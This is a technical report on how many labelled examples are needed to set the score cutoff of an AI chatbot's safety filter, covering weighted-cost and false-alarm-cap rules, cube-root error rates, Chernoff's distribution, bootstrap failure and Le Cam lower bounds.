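# How many labelled examples it takes to set a safety filter's cutoff: minimax lower bounds for threshold estimation

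## Scores, cutoffs and the two ways to choose one

Companies that run AI chatbots usually put safety filters around them. A filter checks what a user writes, or what the chatbot is about to answer, and blocks material the company does not want to let through, such as instructions for a weapon. Many filters give the material a score, which is higher the more likely the material is to be harmful, and act if the score is at or above a cutoff, or threshold. Developers usually pick the cutoff by trying candidates on an evaluation set, a collection of examples already labelled harmful or benign. Because the set is finite, their cutoff is an estimate of the best one, and there is a statistical limit to how good that estimate can be.

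### From score to action

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developers' guide to the company's free filtering service, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The service scores the frame between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories of harm. The score is about 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. The service also returns yes-or-no flags, and the flag for violence is on while the one for graphic violence is off. If those flags come from cutoffs on the scores, the cutoff for violence is at or below 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38.

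The developer decides whether to remove flagged content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block, so a developer may well ignore the flags and choose another cutoff.

The best cutoff depends on what happens when a score exceeds it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter for Anthropic's models. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a high score only sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first cutoff can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra compute and users don't notice it.

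### Two error rates and how common harm is

The filter's false-positive rate is the share of benign examples it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful examples it lets through. Raising the cutoff lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives two versions of each rate. The population version is a probability over all the traffic that might arrive, so nobody can observe it. The sample version can be computed from the evaluation set. For harmful examples, it is the fraction that got through. The number of labelled examples needed depends on how close the sample version has to be to the population version.

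Neither the false-positive rate nor the miss rate depends on prevalence, the share of traffic that is harmful, but the fraction of flags that are correct does. A hypothetical service receives a million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and flags about 10,000 benign ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

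### Minimising a weighted cost

One way to choose a cutoff is to put a price on both errors and look for the lowest total. Write t for the cutoff. The weighted cost is

L(t) = w1 × miss rate(t) + w0 × false-positive rate(t),

where each weight reflects how bad an error is and how common the occasions for it are. With π for the prevalence, c1 for the cost of one miss and c0 for the cost of one false alarm, the weights are w1 = π·c1 and w0 = (1 − π)·c0. In the invented service, suppose that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. Then w1 is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 and w0 is very nearly 1, so the false-positive rate still carries ten times the weight of the miss rate. Harm is rare enough to outweigh its badness.

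The best cutoff, t*, is the one that minimises L over the whole population. To find it, draw the scores of the benign examples as a smooth histogram, the density f0, and those of the harmful examples as another, f1. The miss rate at t is the area under f1 to the left of t, and the false-positive rate is the area under f0 to the right of it. Differentiating gives

L′(t) = w1·f1(t) − w0·f0(t),

and this is zero where

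w1·f1(t*) = w0·f0(t*).

The best cutoff therefore lies where the two weighted densities cross. Raising the cutoff slightly lets through a few more harmful messages, which adds a loss proportional to w1·f1, and spares a few more benign ones, which removes a loss proportional to w0·f0. Raising it further helps as long as the loss removed is larger than the loss added. A crossing is thus a minimum only if the benign curve is higher just below it and the harmful curve is higher just above. Merkl and Mohammadi (2007), in *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds*, point out that if the curves cross only once, and in this direction, no other rule based on the same score does better than a single cutoff. If they cross several times, one has to compare the total loss at each crossing.

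Bayes' rule turns the crossing into a statement about probability. Among messages that score exactly t, the harmful share, or posterior probability of harm, is

p(t) = π·f1(t) / (π·f1(t) + (1 − π)·f0(t)).

Putting the weights into the crossing condition gives c1·p(t*) = c0·(1 − p(t*)), and so

p(t*) = c0 / (c0 + c1).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for general costs, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer security alerts. If misses are a thousand times as bad as false alarms, the filter should act once the probability of harm passes 1 in 1,001. It is then right to flag items just above the cutoff, even though nearly all of them are benign. Elkan gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

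Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose a cutoff by this rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, weighting false positives in ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Other papers use the rule without stating any weights. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, picks the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, and therefore the sum of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly. This is the same rule with w1 = w0, and at a prevalence of one in 10,000 it amounts to treating a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false positive.

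A popular alternative is to choose the cutoff with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful examples caught. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a best F1 of 0.971 on 970 prompts, at a cutoff of 0.60. The paper also cautions that when the filter sits in front of a chatbot, which refuses some prompts by itself, this cutoff may not give the fewest harmful answers for an acceptable rate of refusing benign prompts.

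### Capping false alarms

Deciding how much weight to give a miss is hard, and many operators prefer not to. Instead, they cap the false-positive rate, at 0.1% for example, and accept the resulting miss rate. Because raising the cutoff can only increase the miss rate, the sensible choice is the lowest cutoff that respects the cap. For a cap α, this is the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores, which a share α of benign messages reach or exceed. Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) contrasts it with minimising a weighted sum of errors.

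In practice the developer sorts the benign scores in the evaluation set and counts down from the top. With 10,000 benign examples and a cap of 0.1%, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score, barring ties. This method uses no harmful examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a cutoff of this kind and notes that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set cutoffs so that their filter refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A developer can also cap the miss rate instead. For their filter's first stage, which takes little compute, Cunningham and colleagues chose a cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

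The two rules can give very different cutoffs. Tong and colleagues use a toy case in which benign scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. These curves overlap much more than a good filter's would. The table applies both rules to them, using original calculations not taken from their paper.

| Rule | Cutoff | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
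|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost, equal weights | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Weighted cost, w0 = 10 × w1 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Cap of 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| Cap of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

Every cap implies a pair of weights. At the cutoff of 3.09, the harmful curve is about 65 times as high as the benign one, so the 0.1% cap is the right choice only if the operator gives the false-positive rate about 65 times the weight of the miss rate. A change in traffic also affects the two rules differently. If the prevalence in the second row doubles, the best cutoff falls from 2.15 to 1.80, but a cutoff set by a cap stays the same as long as the distribution of benign scores doesn't change.

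### Two things called calibration

Cunningham and colleagues write that they "calibrated classifier thresholds", meaning they chose cutoffs to hit a target. OpenAI uses the word similarly when it warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration after it upgrades the underlying model.

In most of the machine-learning literature, calibration instead means that scores behave as probabilities. A calibrated model is correct in 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine filters built on language models against this standard in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. Even the best filter for user prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points,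 and the filters tended to be overconfident. Newer filters can do better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 8.75 points for their own filter and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, an existing one.

A filter can fail this test and still have its cutoff in the right place. If scores run from 0 to 1, squaring every score and the cutoff changes what the scores mean but not which messages the filter flags. Tong and colleagues therefore require only that higher scores go with a higher chance of harm. Elkan similarly advises finding the cutoff empirically when a model's probabilities are too extreme but its ranking is sound.

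If the scores were trustworthy probabilities, the first rule would require no search, because the cutoff would be c0/(c0 + c1). But the probabilities have to be right near the cutoff and at the prevalence of the real traffic. Lek and colleagues compute a probability of harm assuming that harmful and benign text are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a message is harmful. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the correction for base rates that Elkan proves gives the same message a probability of harm of about 0.09%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps this adjustment separate from the one for error costs, which is useful because an evaluation set often contains a far higher proportion of harmful text than the traffic does.

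### What a rate says, and what a worst case says

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability, and someone estimates it by the share of heads in n tosses. For a coin that is close to fair, the typical error is about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000. The error shrinks at the rate n^(-1/2), so halving it takes four times as many tosses and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Equivalently, an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses (Tyagi and Mohan, 2019, *Lecture 1*).

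Measuring the false-positive rate of a fixed cutoff works the same way, with each benign example as a toss and each flag as a head. Finding the best cutoff under the weighted-cost rule is harder. Under common conditions, the error in the estimated cutoff shrinks only as n^(-1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times. The rate alone doesn't determine whether 1,000 examples are enough, because that also depends on the constant in front of it.

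Perhaps a cleverer method than counting heads would do better. To rule that out one needs a statement about all methods at once, and here a difficulty arises, because a "method" that ignores the tosses and always answers 50% is perfect when the coin happens to be fair. Minimax theory deals with this by judging each method on the case that suits it worst. *Minimax Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, defines the minimax risk as

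R(n) = the minimum over all methods of the maximum over all distributions in a class of the expected error.

A minimax lower bound is a proof that R(n) cannot fall below some value. Suppose one coin has a 50% probability of heads and another has 51%. A hundred tosses give an average of 50 heads for the first and 51 for the second, with a standard deviation of about 5 for both, so the data hardly distinguish them. No estimate is less than half a percentage point from both probabilities, so any method must often be off by at least half a point on at least one of the coins. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, makes this argument precise and shows that no method beats the n^(-1/2) rate.

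A minimax lower bound describes the hardest case in a stated class of distributions, so a particular coin or filter may be easier. If we know more, for instance that both score curves are bell-shaped, the class is smaller and the error may shrink faster as labelled examples are added.

The worst case may be a different distribution for each n, while a real filter faces just one. Merkl and Mohammadi address this concern for cutoffs by keeping the distribution fixed as n grows. For any method and any claimed rate faster than n^(-1/3), their smooth class contains a fixed distribution on which the method fails to achieve that rate, with a probability of roughly a quarter or more, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

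The cutoff that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates is at the point where two unknown curves cross, while the cutoff that keeps one error rate under a cap is far out in the tail of one of those curves. This report is about how many labelled examples each rule needs.

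## Where the best cutoff lies, how well it performs, and what missing it costs

An operator who minimises a weighted cost may want to learn three things from an evaluation set: the location of the best cutoff, t*, the filter's cost at t*, and how far the chosen cutoff's cost exceeds that minimum. These are easy to confuse, but they depend differently on the number of labelled examples, n. Under common conditions, the error in the location shrinks as n^(-1/3), the error in the measured cost as n^(-1/2), and the excess cost as n^(-2/3). With a thousand times as many examples, the location error falls to a tenth, the error in the measured cost to about a thirtieth, and the excess cost to a hundredth.

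### An example with a known answer

Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the probability of harm equals the score, so that 70% of the messages scoring 0.7 are harmful. Half of all messages are then harmful, which is far more than a real service sees but keeps the arithmetic simple. If a miss and a false alarm each have a weight of 1, the weighted cost is the share of all messages that the filter gets wrong.

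A filter with cutoff t misses the harmful messages below t, which make up t²/2 of the traffic, and flags the benign ones above it, which make up (1 − t)²/2. Adding the two gives

L(t) = t²/2 + (1 − t)²/2 = 0.25 + (t − 0.5)².

The best cutoff is therefore 0.5, where the filter misclassifies 25% of messages. Any other cutoff t raises the error rate by (t − 0.5)².

The operator knows none of this, so they count the errors that each possible cutoff makes on n labelled examples and choose the cutoff with the fewest. The table gives the typical result. All figures for this example are original calculations, and those for the chosen cutoff come from a large-sample formula.

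| Quantity | Shrinks as | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the chosen cutoff | n^(-1/3) | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| Standard deviation of the cost measured at 0.5 | n^(-1/2) | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Mean excess cost of the chosen cutoff | n^(-2/3) | 0.0026 | 0.00012 |

With 1,000 examples, the chosen cutoff can easily be 0.45 or 0.55 instead of 0.5, but the filter's loss averages only about 1% above the minimum.

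### Where the cube root comes from

In an evaluation set of n = 1,000 messages, cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.51 differ only on the messages that score between them, of which there are about ten. On average, 5.05 of the ten are harmful and 4.95 are benign, so the higher cutoff makes 0.1 more errors. But this difference varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, so each cutoff is almost equally likely to look better.

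About 100 examples score between 0.50 and 0.60, of which on average 55 are harmful and 45 benign. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60 therefore adds 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Raising it to 0.70 adds 40 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 14, so few samples favour 0.70 over 0.50. The chosen cutoff therefore usually lies within about 0.1 of the best one.

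The same comparison works for any n. Let d be the distance between a cutoff and t*. The true cost curve is flat at its minimum, so moving a distance d away adds a cost proportional to d². The noise in the comparison comes only from the examples in between, and their number is proportional to n·d. The difference in the error counts therefore varies by about √(nd). Dividing by n turns counts into costs, so the difference in measured cost varies by about √(d/n). Noise can hide the true difference as long as

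d² ≤ √(d/n), which means d^(3/2) ≤ n^(-1/2), or d ≤ n^(-1/3).

This distance is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and about 0.022 for 100,000.

The same balance appears, for classifiers that minimise the number of errors, in a sketch that Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, give before their formal proof. Write Ln(t) for the cost measured on the evaluation set and t̂ for the cutoff that minimises it. Because Ln(t̂) is at most Ln(t*), the excess cost cannot be larger than the noise in the comparison:

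L(t̂) − L(t*) ≤ [Ln(t*) − L(t*)] − [Ln(t̂) − L(t̂)].

The left side grows like d² and the right side is typically of size √(d/n), so d cannot be much larger than n^(-1/3). The excess cost is proportional to d², so it shrinks as n^(-2/3). Their theorem requires the cost to have a single lowest point, away from the ends of the score range. The scores must also have positive density around that point, and the probability of harm must have a nonzero slope there. Merkl and Mohammadi prove that under similar conditions no other method improves on either rate.

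Most familiar estimates have a smaller error because their loss is smooth. Suppose we estimate an average by least squares and move the estimate by d. Each example's loss changes in proportion to d, so the noise in the comparison is about d/√n. Balancing that noise against d², the increase in expected loss, gives d = n^(-1/2). Moving a filter's cutoff by d changes the loss completely on a few examples and not at all on the rest. The noise is then √(d/n), which is much larger than d/√n when d is small.

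### Chernoff's distribution

The balancing argument gives the size of the error but not its distribution. Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, found the distribution for a wide class of estimators. Their method amounts to magnifying the cost curve around t*, by n^(1/3) horizontally and n^(2/3) vertically. A parabola keeps its shape under this magnification. The noise stays comparable to the parabola in size and approaches Brownian motion, the random path formed by adding up many tiny independent steps.

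In the example, the magnified curve of measured loss approaches s² + W(s), where s is the magnified distance from t* and W is a Brownian path running in both directions from W(0) = 0. The magnified error, n^(1/3)(t̂ − 0.5), approaches the value of s that minimises s² + W(s).

Statisticians call the distribution of this position Chernoff's distribution, because it apparently first arose in Herman Chernoff's 1964 work on estimating the peak of a density. It has no simple formula, and early attempts to compute it by solving a differential equation were numerically unstable. *Computing Chernoff's Distribution* (Groeneboom and Wellner, 2001) tabulates it accurately. It is symmetric around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.513, and 95% of it lies between −0.998 and 0.998. For 1,000 examples, n^(1/3) is 10, and dividing by it gives the 0.051 in the table and a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.60 for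 the chosen cutoff. With 100,000 examples, the range is 0.478 to 0.522. Very large errors are rarer than under a bell curve, because the tails fall off roughly as exp(−2|z|³/3).

The excess cost is the square of the location error, so its distribution is skewed. With 1,000 examples, it is below about 0.0012 in half of samples and above about 0.01 in one in twenty.

### The measured cost is noisy and too low

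The error rate at a fixed cutoff is the share of examples that the filter gets wrong, so measuring it is like estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. In the example, the measurement's standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75/n), or 0.014 for 1,000 examples, about five times the mean excess error rate of 0.0026. The same sample can still identify a cutoff that close to the best because neighbouring cutoffs share most of their noise. If a sample happens to contain unusually many benign messages with scores above 0.9, the measured error rate rises by the same amount at every cutoff near 0.5, and this doesn't affect which of them looks best.

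Operators often report the average loss at the chosen cutoff, measured on the same examples they used to choose it. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Minimum Empirical Risk* shows that the lowest measured loss has an error of order n^(-1/2), even when the loss function is discontinuous, as it is here. But this estimate is biased downward, because the operator picked the cutoff that happened to do well on those examples.

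The size of the bias follows from a result in *Moments of the location of the maximum of Brownian motion* (Janson, 2012). When the parabola s² is subtracted from Brownian motion, the average height of the maximum is three times the average squared distance of its location from the centre. In the example, the lowest measured cost is therefore on average about 3 × 0.0026, or 0.008, below the true minimum, while the true cost of the chosen cutoff is on average 0.0026 above it. An operator with 1,000 examples would on average report an error rate of 24.2% for a filter whose true error rate is 25.3%. This bias shrinks as n^(-2/3), faster than the noise, so it matters most for small evaluation sets.

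Yuan, Li and Wu (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point*, observed a similar bias in simulations of a medical test. The Youden index is one minus the sum of the two error rates, and in one of their settings its true maximum is 0.2. Estimating that maximum by trying every cutoff in a sample of 50 healthy and 50 diseased people gave a value 40% too high on average. The excess was 27% with 100 people in each group and 18% with 200. Each doubling of the sample multiplied the bias by about 0.66, close to the 0.63 that a rate of n^(-2/3) implies.

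### A small excess cost can hide a large change in misses

Moving the cutoff slightly away from t* barely changes the weighted cost, because the change in misses and the opposite change in false alarms nearly cancel once weighted. Each error rate on its own still changes in proportion to the distance moved.

In the example the miss rate is t² and the false-positive rate is (1 − t)². Near 0.5, raising the cutoff by 0.01 adds one percentage point to the miss rate and takes one off the false-positive rate. A standard deviation of 0.051 in the cutoff therefore means that the miss rate varies by about 5 percentage points between samples. The ends of the 95% range for 1,000 examples are further apart still:

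| Cutoff | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16% | 36% | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 16% | 0.26 |

If two teams each labelled 1,000 messages from the same traffic, their filters' miss rates would typically differ by about 7 percentage points, but both filters would have nearly the lowest possible cost.

When the weights are unequal, a small shift in the cutoff changes the error rate with the lower weight more. At the crossing w1·f1(t*) = w0·f0(t*), so the miss rate changes by w0/w1 times as much as the false-positive rate. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best cutoff was 2.15 when w0 was ten times w1. Raising that cutoff by 0.1 raises the miss rate by 3.9 percentage points and lowers the false-positive rate by about 0.4, but the weighted cost rises by only half a percent.

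A misplaced cutoff can matter even if it hardly changes the weighted total of misses and false alarms. Mohammadi and van de Geer acknowledge that one may find the prediction error more useful than the location of the threshold. This is a good argument if the weights are exactly right, because the operator has already said how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. But weights are usually rough guesses, and misses and false alarms affect different people. A false alarm inconveniences someone with an innocent question, whereas a miss may help someone build a weapon. An operator who has promised a regulator a particular miss rate also cannot offset a higher one with fewer false alarms.

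The number of examples needed depends heavily on which of these the operator cares about. In the example, about 1,000 are enough to keep the mean excess cost near 1% of the minimum, but reducing the standard deviation of the miss rate to one percentage point takes about 135,000.

### Measuring a cutoff that no longer moves

Although the miss rate at the chosen cutoff varies a lot between samples, it is easy to measure once the operator fixes the cutoff. Suppose they choose 0.55, where the true miss rate is about 30%, and then label 1,000 new messages. About 500 will be harmful, so the measured miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 100,000 new messages this falls to 0.2 points, the usual n^(-1/2) rate.

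The balancing argument doesn't apply here because the new examples play no part in choosing the cutoff. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) covers the more general case where a researcher makes a choice on one part of the data and measures something on the rest. It derives bell-shaped errors of order n^(-1/2) around the value for the choice actually made, which for a filter is the miss rate at 0.55. The test set gives little information about how far 0.55 is from the best cutoff. An operator who adjusts the cutoff after seeing the results needs another fresh set to measure the new one without bias.

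Measuring the error rates on a fresh set of examples mainly removes bias. The original evaluation set also gives the miss rate to within order n^(-1/2), because the measured miss rates are close to the true ones at all cutoffs at once. But the operator chose the cutoff because it produced few errors on that set, so with 1,000 examples, each of the two error rates looks about one percentage point too low on average.

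Setting examples aside for testing leaves fewer for choosing the cutoff. If the operator splits 1,000 examples in half, the standard deviation of the cutoff rises by 26%, to about 0.065, and the mean excess cost rises by 59%, to about 0.0042. The split may still be worthwhile, since the excess cost is under 2% of the minimum and the operator gets an unbiased measurement of both error rates.

### Score units and shares of traffic

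An error of 0.051 in a cutoff may mean little by itself, because the units of a score are arbitrary. Developers could convert the scores in the example to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), without changing the order of any two messages. The best cutoff would then be 0 instead of 0.5, and the standard deviation would be about 0.2 instead of 0.051, but every filtering decision would stay the same.

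Measuring the distance between two cutoffs by the share of traffic that scores between them avoids this problem, because that share stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In the example, the scores are evenly spread, so an error of 0.051 is 5.1% of traffic, and it remains 5.1% after any such rescaling. The sample the operator happened to draw changes how the filter treats these messages.

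This measure also allows a comparison between filters. Let k be the slope of the probability of harm at the cutoff, measured per unit share of traffic. In the example k is 1, as the probability rises by one percentage point for each 1% of traffic. Let p* be the probability of harm at which the filter should act, c0/(c0 + c1). For an evaluation set drawn at random from the traffic, the standard deviation of the cutoff, as a share of traffic, is approximately

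0.51 × (4p*(1 − p*) / (k²n))^(1/3).

This original calculation applies a standard scaling of Chernoff's distribution to filters. The quantity p*(1 − p*) measures how mixed the labels are near the cutoff, and k measures how quickly the mixture changes. With equal costs and 1,000 labelled examples, a sharper filter, for which the probability of harm climbs ten times as steeply, has a cutoff with a standard deviation of 1.1% of traffic, compared with 5.1% in the example. A sharper filter therefore needs far fewer labelled examples for the same precision.

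### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Efron's bootstrap, the usual tool for putting an interval around a reported cutoff, gives the wrong uncertainty for the location of a tuned cutoff, however large the evaluation set. The operator draws n examples from the evaluation set with replacement, chooses a cutoff on this new sample, repeats the procedure many times, and uses the spread of the resulting cutoffs to estimate the uncertainty. The bootstrap does work well for the miss rate at a fixed cutoff.

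The bootstrap treats the evaluation set as if it were the whole population, so it uses the measured cost curve in place of the true one, which is a smooth parabola near t*. With 1,000 examples, the errors in the cutoff are of order 0.1. Over that distance the true curve in the example rises by 0.01, but the noise in the measured curve is also about 0.01. The bootstrap therefore minimizes a jagged curve with accidental dips. Adding examples doesn't help, because the relevant distance shrinks too and the noise stays as large as the rise. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain that resampling adds the right kind of random variation but adds it to a curve with the wrong shape.

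The resulting intervals can be too narrow or too wide. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) reports a simulation where cube-root errors dominate. Intervals of one common type, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so about 78% of the time with one version of the bootstrap and 85% with another. Two other types contained it too often. The paper studies observations that depend on one another in several ways, so the exact percentages may not hold for independently drawn messages.

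### Intervals that work

The most direct replacement uses Chernoff's distribution. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, construct such intervals for the point at which a decision tree splits its data. They were interested in the Everglades, where ecologists use split points to find the phosphorus concentration at which the ecosystem loses its balance. For a filter, the operator would estimate p* and k, put them into the formula above and replace 0.51 with 0.998 to get the half-width of a 95% interval. The slope is hard to estimate, however. If the probability of harm changes slowly near the cutoff, the estimated slope may be close to zero, which makes the interval very wide.

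Subsampling avoids estimating the slope. The operator draws many subsets of m examples without replacement, with m much smaller than n, and chooses a cutoff on each. These cutoffs vary over distances of order m^(-1/3), which are large enough for the cost curve measured on all n examples to look like a smooth parabola. The operator then multiplies their spread by (m/n)^(1/3). In the example, with n = 100,000 and m = 1,000, the subsets would give a standard deviation of about 0.051, and multiplying by 0.215 gives the correct 0.011. Banerjee and McKeague warn that the choice of m strongly affects the precision of the interval, and recommend choosing it from the data. The free R package *moonboot* (2024) implements methods of this kind, and its documentation includes tests on an estimator with cube-root errors.

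Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa keep samples of size n and repair the curve instead. They subtract the jagged measured curve from the quantity that the bootstrap optimises and put a smooth parabola in its place. The operator needs only an estimate of the parabola's curvature, which they can get from the measured cost at the chosen cutoff and at a distance h on either side:

curvature ≈ [Ln(t̂ + h) − 2Ln(t̂) + Ln(t̂ − h)] / h².

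The distance h has to be much larger than the typical error in the cutoff, or noise will dominate the curvature estimate. In the example, the true curvature is 2. With 1,000 examples, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at h = 0.1, which makes it useless, and about 0.3 at h = 0.3. A large h works especially well here because the cost curve is an exact parabola. On other curves, a large h biases the estimate, and the best h shrinks slowly as n grows, in proportion to n^(-1/7).

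The resulting intervals have the stated coverage in large samples only if the limiting distribution has no jumps. Chernoff's distribution has none, and Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues (2025) prove in *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the arg max* that the limiting distributions for several problems that involve tuning more than one parameter at once also have none.

Another option is a smoothed bootstrap, which draws samples from a smooth estimate of the distribution of scores and labels. *Generative modeling for the bootstrap* (2026) describes smoothed bootstraps as the typical choice for irregular estimators of this kind, and investigates whether samples from a generative model could replace them. With either method, the interval is reliable only if the estimated distribution is accurate near the cutoff.

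These methods all assume that the error shrinks at a known rate or that the cost curve has a particular shape. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (Takatsu and Kuchibhotla, 2025) presents a method that needs neither assumption. To apply it to a filter, the operator uses half of the evaluation set to choose a provisional cutoff. On the other half, the operator compares every possible cutoff with the provisional one and discards those whose measured cost is higher by more than chance can easily explain. The best cutoff is usually kept, because its true cost is never higher than that of the provisional cutoff.

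The set of surviving cutoffs adapts to the problem, shrinking at close to the cube-root rate when that is the best possible. But it tends to be wide and can have gaps. In the case with 1,000 labelled examples, if the provisional cutoff is exactly 0.5 and the second half shows the average pattern, the operator would keep every cutoff from about 0.32 to 0.68. An interval based on Chernoff's distribution and the true slope would run from 0.40 to 0.60.

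## Le Cam's two-point bound, step by step

An operator who picks the cutoff with the fewest weighted errors on the evaluation set typically misses the best cutoff by an amount of order n^(-1/3). Statisticians use an argument named after Lucien Le Cam to show that no method, including smoothing the score curves first, can do better. They construct two populations whose best cutoffs differ but whose evaluation sets are so similar that nobody can reliably tell which population a set came from. Every method must then often misplace the cutoff for at least one of the two populations.

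### How alike two populations are

The total variation distance, TV, between the two populations, A and B, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if a single observation is always enough to tell which one it came from. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time have a TV of 0.01 for one toss and about 0.08 for a hundred tosses. The event that best separates the coins over a hundred tosses is "at least 51 heads", which has a probability of about 46% with the fair coin and 54% with the other.

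This distance limits how well anyone can guess the population. Suppose a test guesses B whenever the data fall in some set S, and A otherwise. If A is the truth, the test is wrong with probability A(S), and if B is the truth, with probability 1 − B(S). These add up to 1 − [B(S) − A(S)], which is at least 1 − TV, so at least one of them is at least

½ × (1 − TV).

For the hundred tosses this is 46%, so even the best test is hardly better than guessing. In the lecture slides *Lower Bounds*, Kandasamy proves that the test with the smallest sum of errors chooses the population under which the observed data are more probable.

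Total variation is awkward to compute for a large evaluation set, because the distances for single examples don't simply add up. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, does add up. It is defined as

KL(A, B) = the average, under A, of log(probability under A / probability under B),

and measures how much evidence for A over B one observation from A provides on average. For n independent examples it is n times as large as for one. Pinsker's inequality then turns it into a limit on the total variation distance:

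TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The relative entropy between the two coins is about 0.0002 per toss, or 0.02 for a hundred tosses, so TV is at most 0.1, slightly above the true value of 0.08. Oechtering's lecture slides recommend this form of the inequality for Le Cam's method. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves a weaker form without the factor of 2, which gives a bound of 0.14 here.

### From a guess to an estimate

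Le Cam's lemma turns the limit on guessing into a limit on estimation. Let d be the distance between the best cutoffs of A and B, and let TV be the total variation distance between their evaluation sets of n examples. Then for every method, in at least one of the two populations,

the probability of an error of at least d/2 is at least ½ × (1 − TV).

Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, proves the lemma by turning any estimate of the cutoff into a guess about which of the two populations the examples came from. The operator estimates the cutoff by any method, then guesses the population whose best cutoff is nearer to the estimate. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is at least as close to the wrong cutoff as to the right one, and because the two cutoffs are d apart, it is at least d/2 from the right one. Any method therefore makes errors of at least d/2 at least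 as often as the best possible test guesses wrong.

An operator who always answers with the midpoint between the two cutoffs is wrong by exactly d/2 in both populations, so the lemma would be false for any distance larger than d/2. The proof uses only the distance between the cutoffs, so it also works for cutoffs that cap false alarms.

### A bump in the probability of harm

A strong bound requires two populations with a large d and a small relative entropy. Let A be the example from the previous section, where scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the probability of harm equals the score, and the best cutoff under equal weights is 0.5. Population B has the same scores, but a triangular bump is added to its probability of harm. The bump has height ε/2 at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at a distance ε on either side. If ε is 0.1, 55% of the messages scoring 0.5 are harmful in B instead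 of 50%, and the populations are identical below 0.4 and above 0.6. The figures for this pair are original calculations.

The bump moves the best cutoff to the left. At a score of 0.5 − u, the probability of harm in B is

0.5 − u + (ε − u)/2,

and this equals 0.5 when u = ε/3. The best cutoffs are therefore ε/3 apart.

The labels contain very little information about whether the bump is there. When the probability of harm is close to one half and differs by Δ between the populations, the relative entropy of one label is about 2Δ². Averaging this over all scores gives

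KL ≈ 2 × (ε/2)² × (2ε/3) = ε³/3 per example.

The information per example is proportional to ε³. Two factors of ε come from the height of the bump, which is squared, and the third comes from its width, because only messages that score within the bump are informative. Halving ε therefore halves the distance between the cutoffs but divides the information per example by eight.

With n examples, the relative entropy is nε³/3, which is at most 1/2 when ε is at most (1.5/n)^(1/3). Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1/2. With ε set to its largest allowed value, Le Cam's lemma implies that every method has an error of at least ε/6, or about 0.19 × n^(-1/3), with probability at least 1/4 in A or in B.

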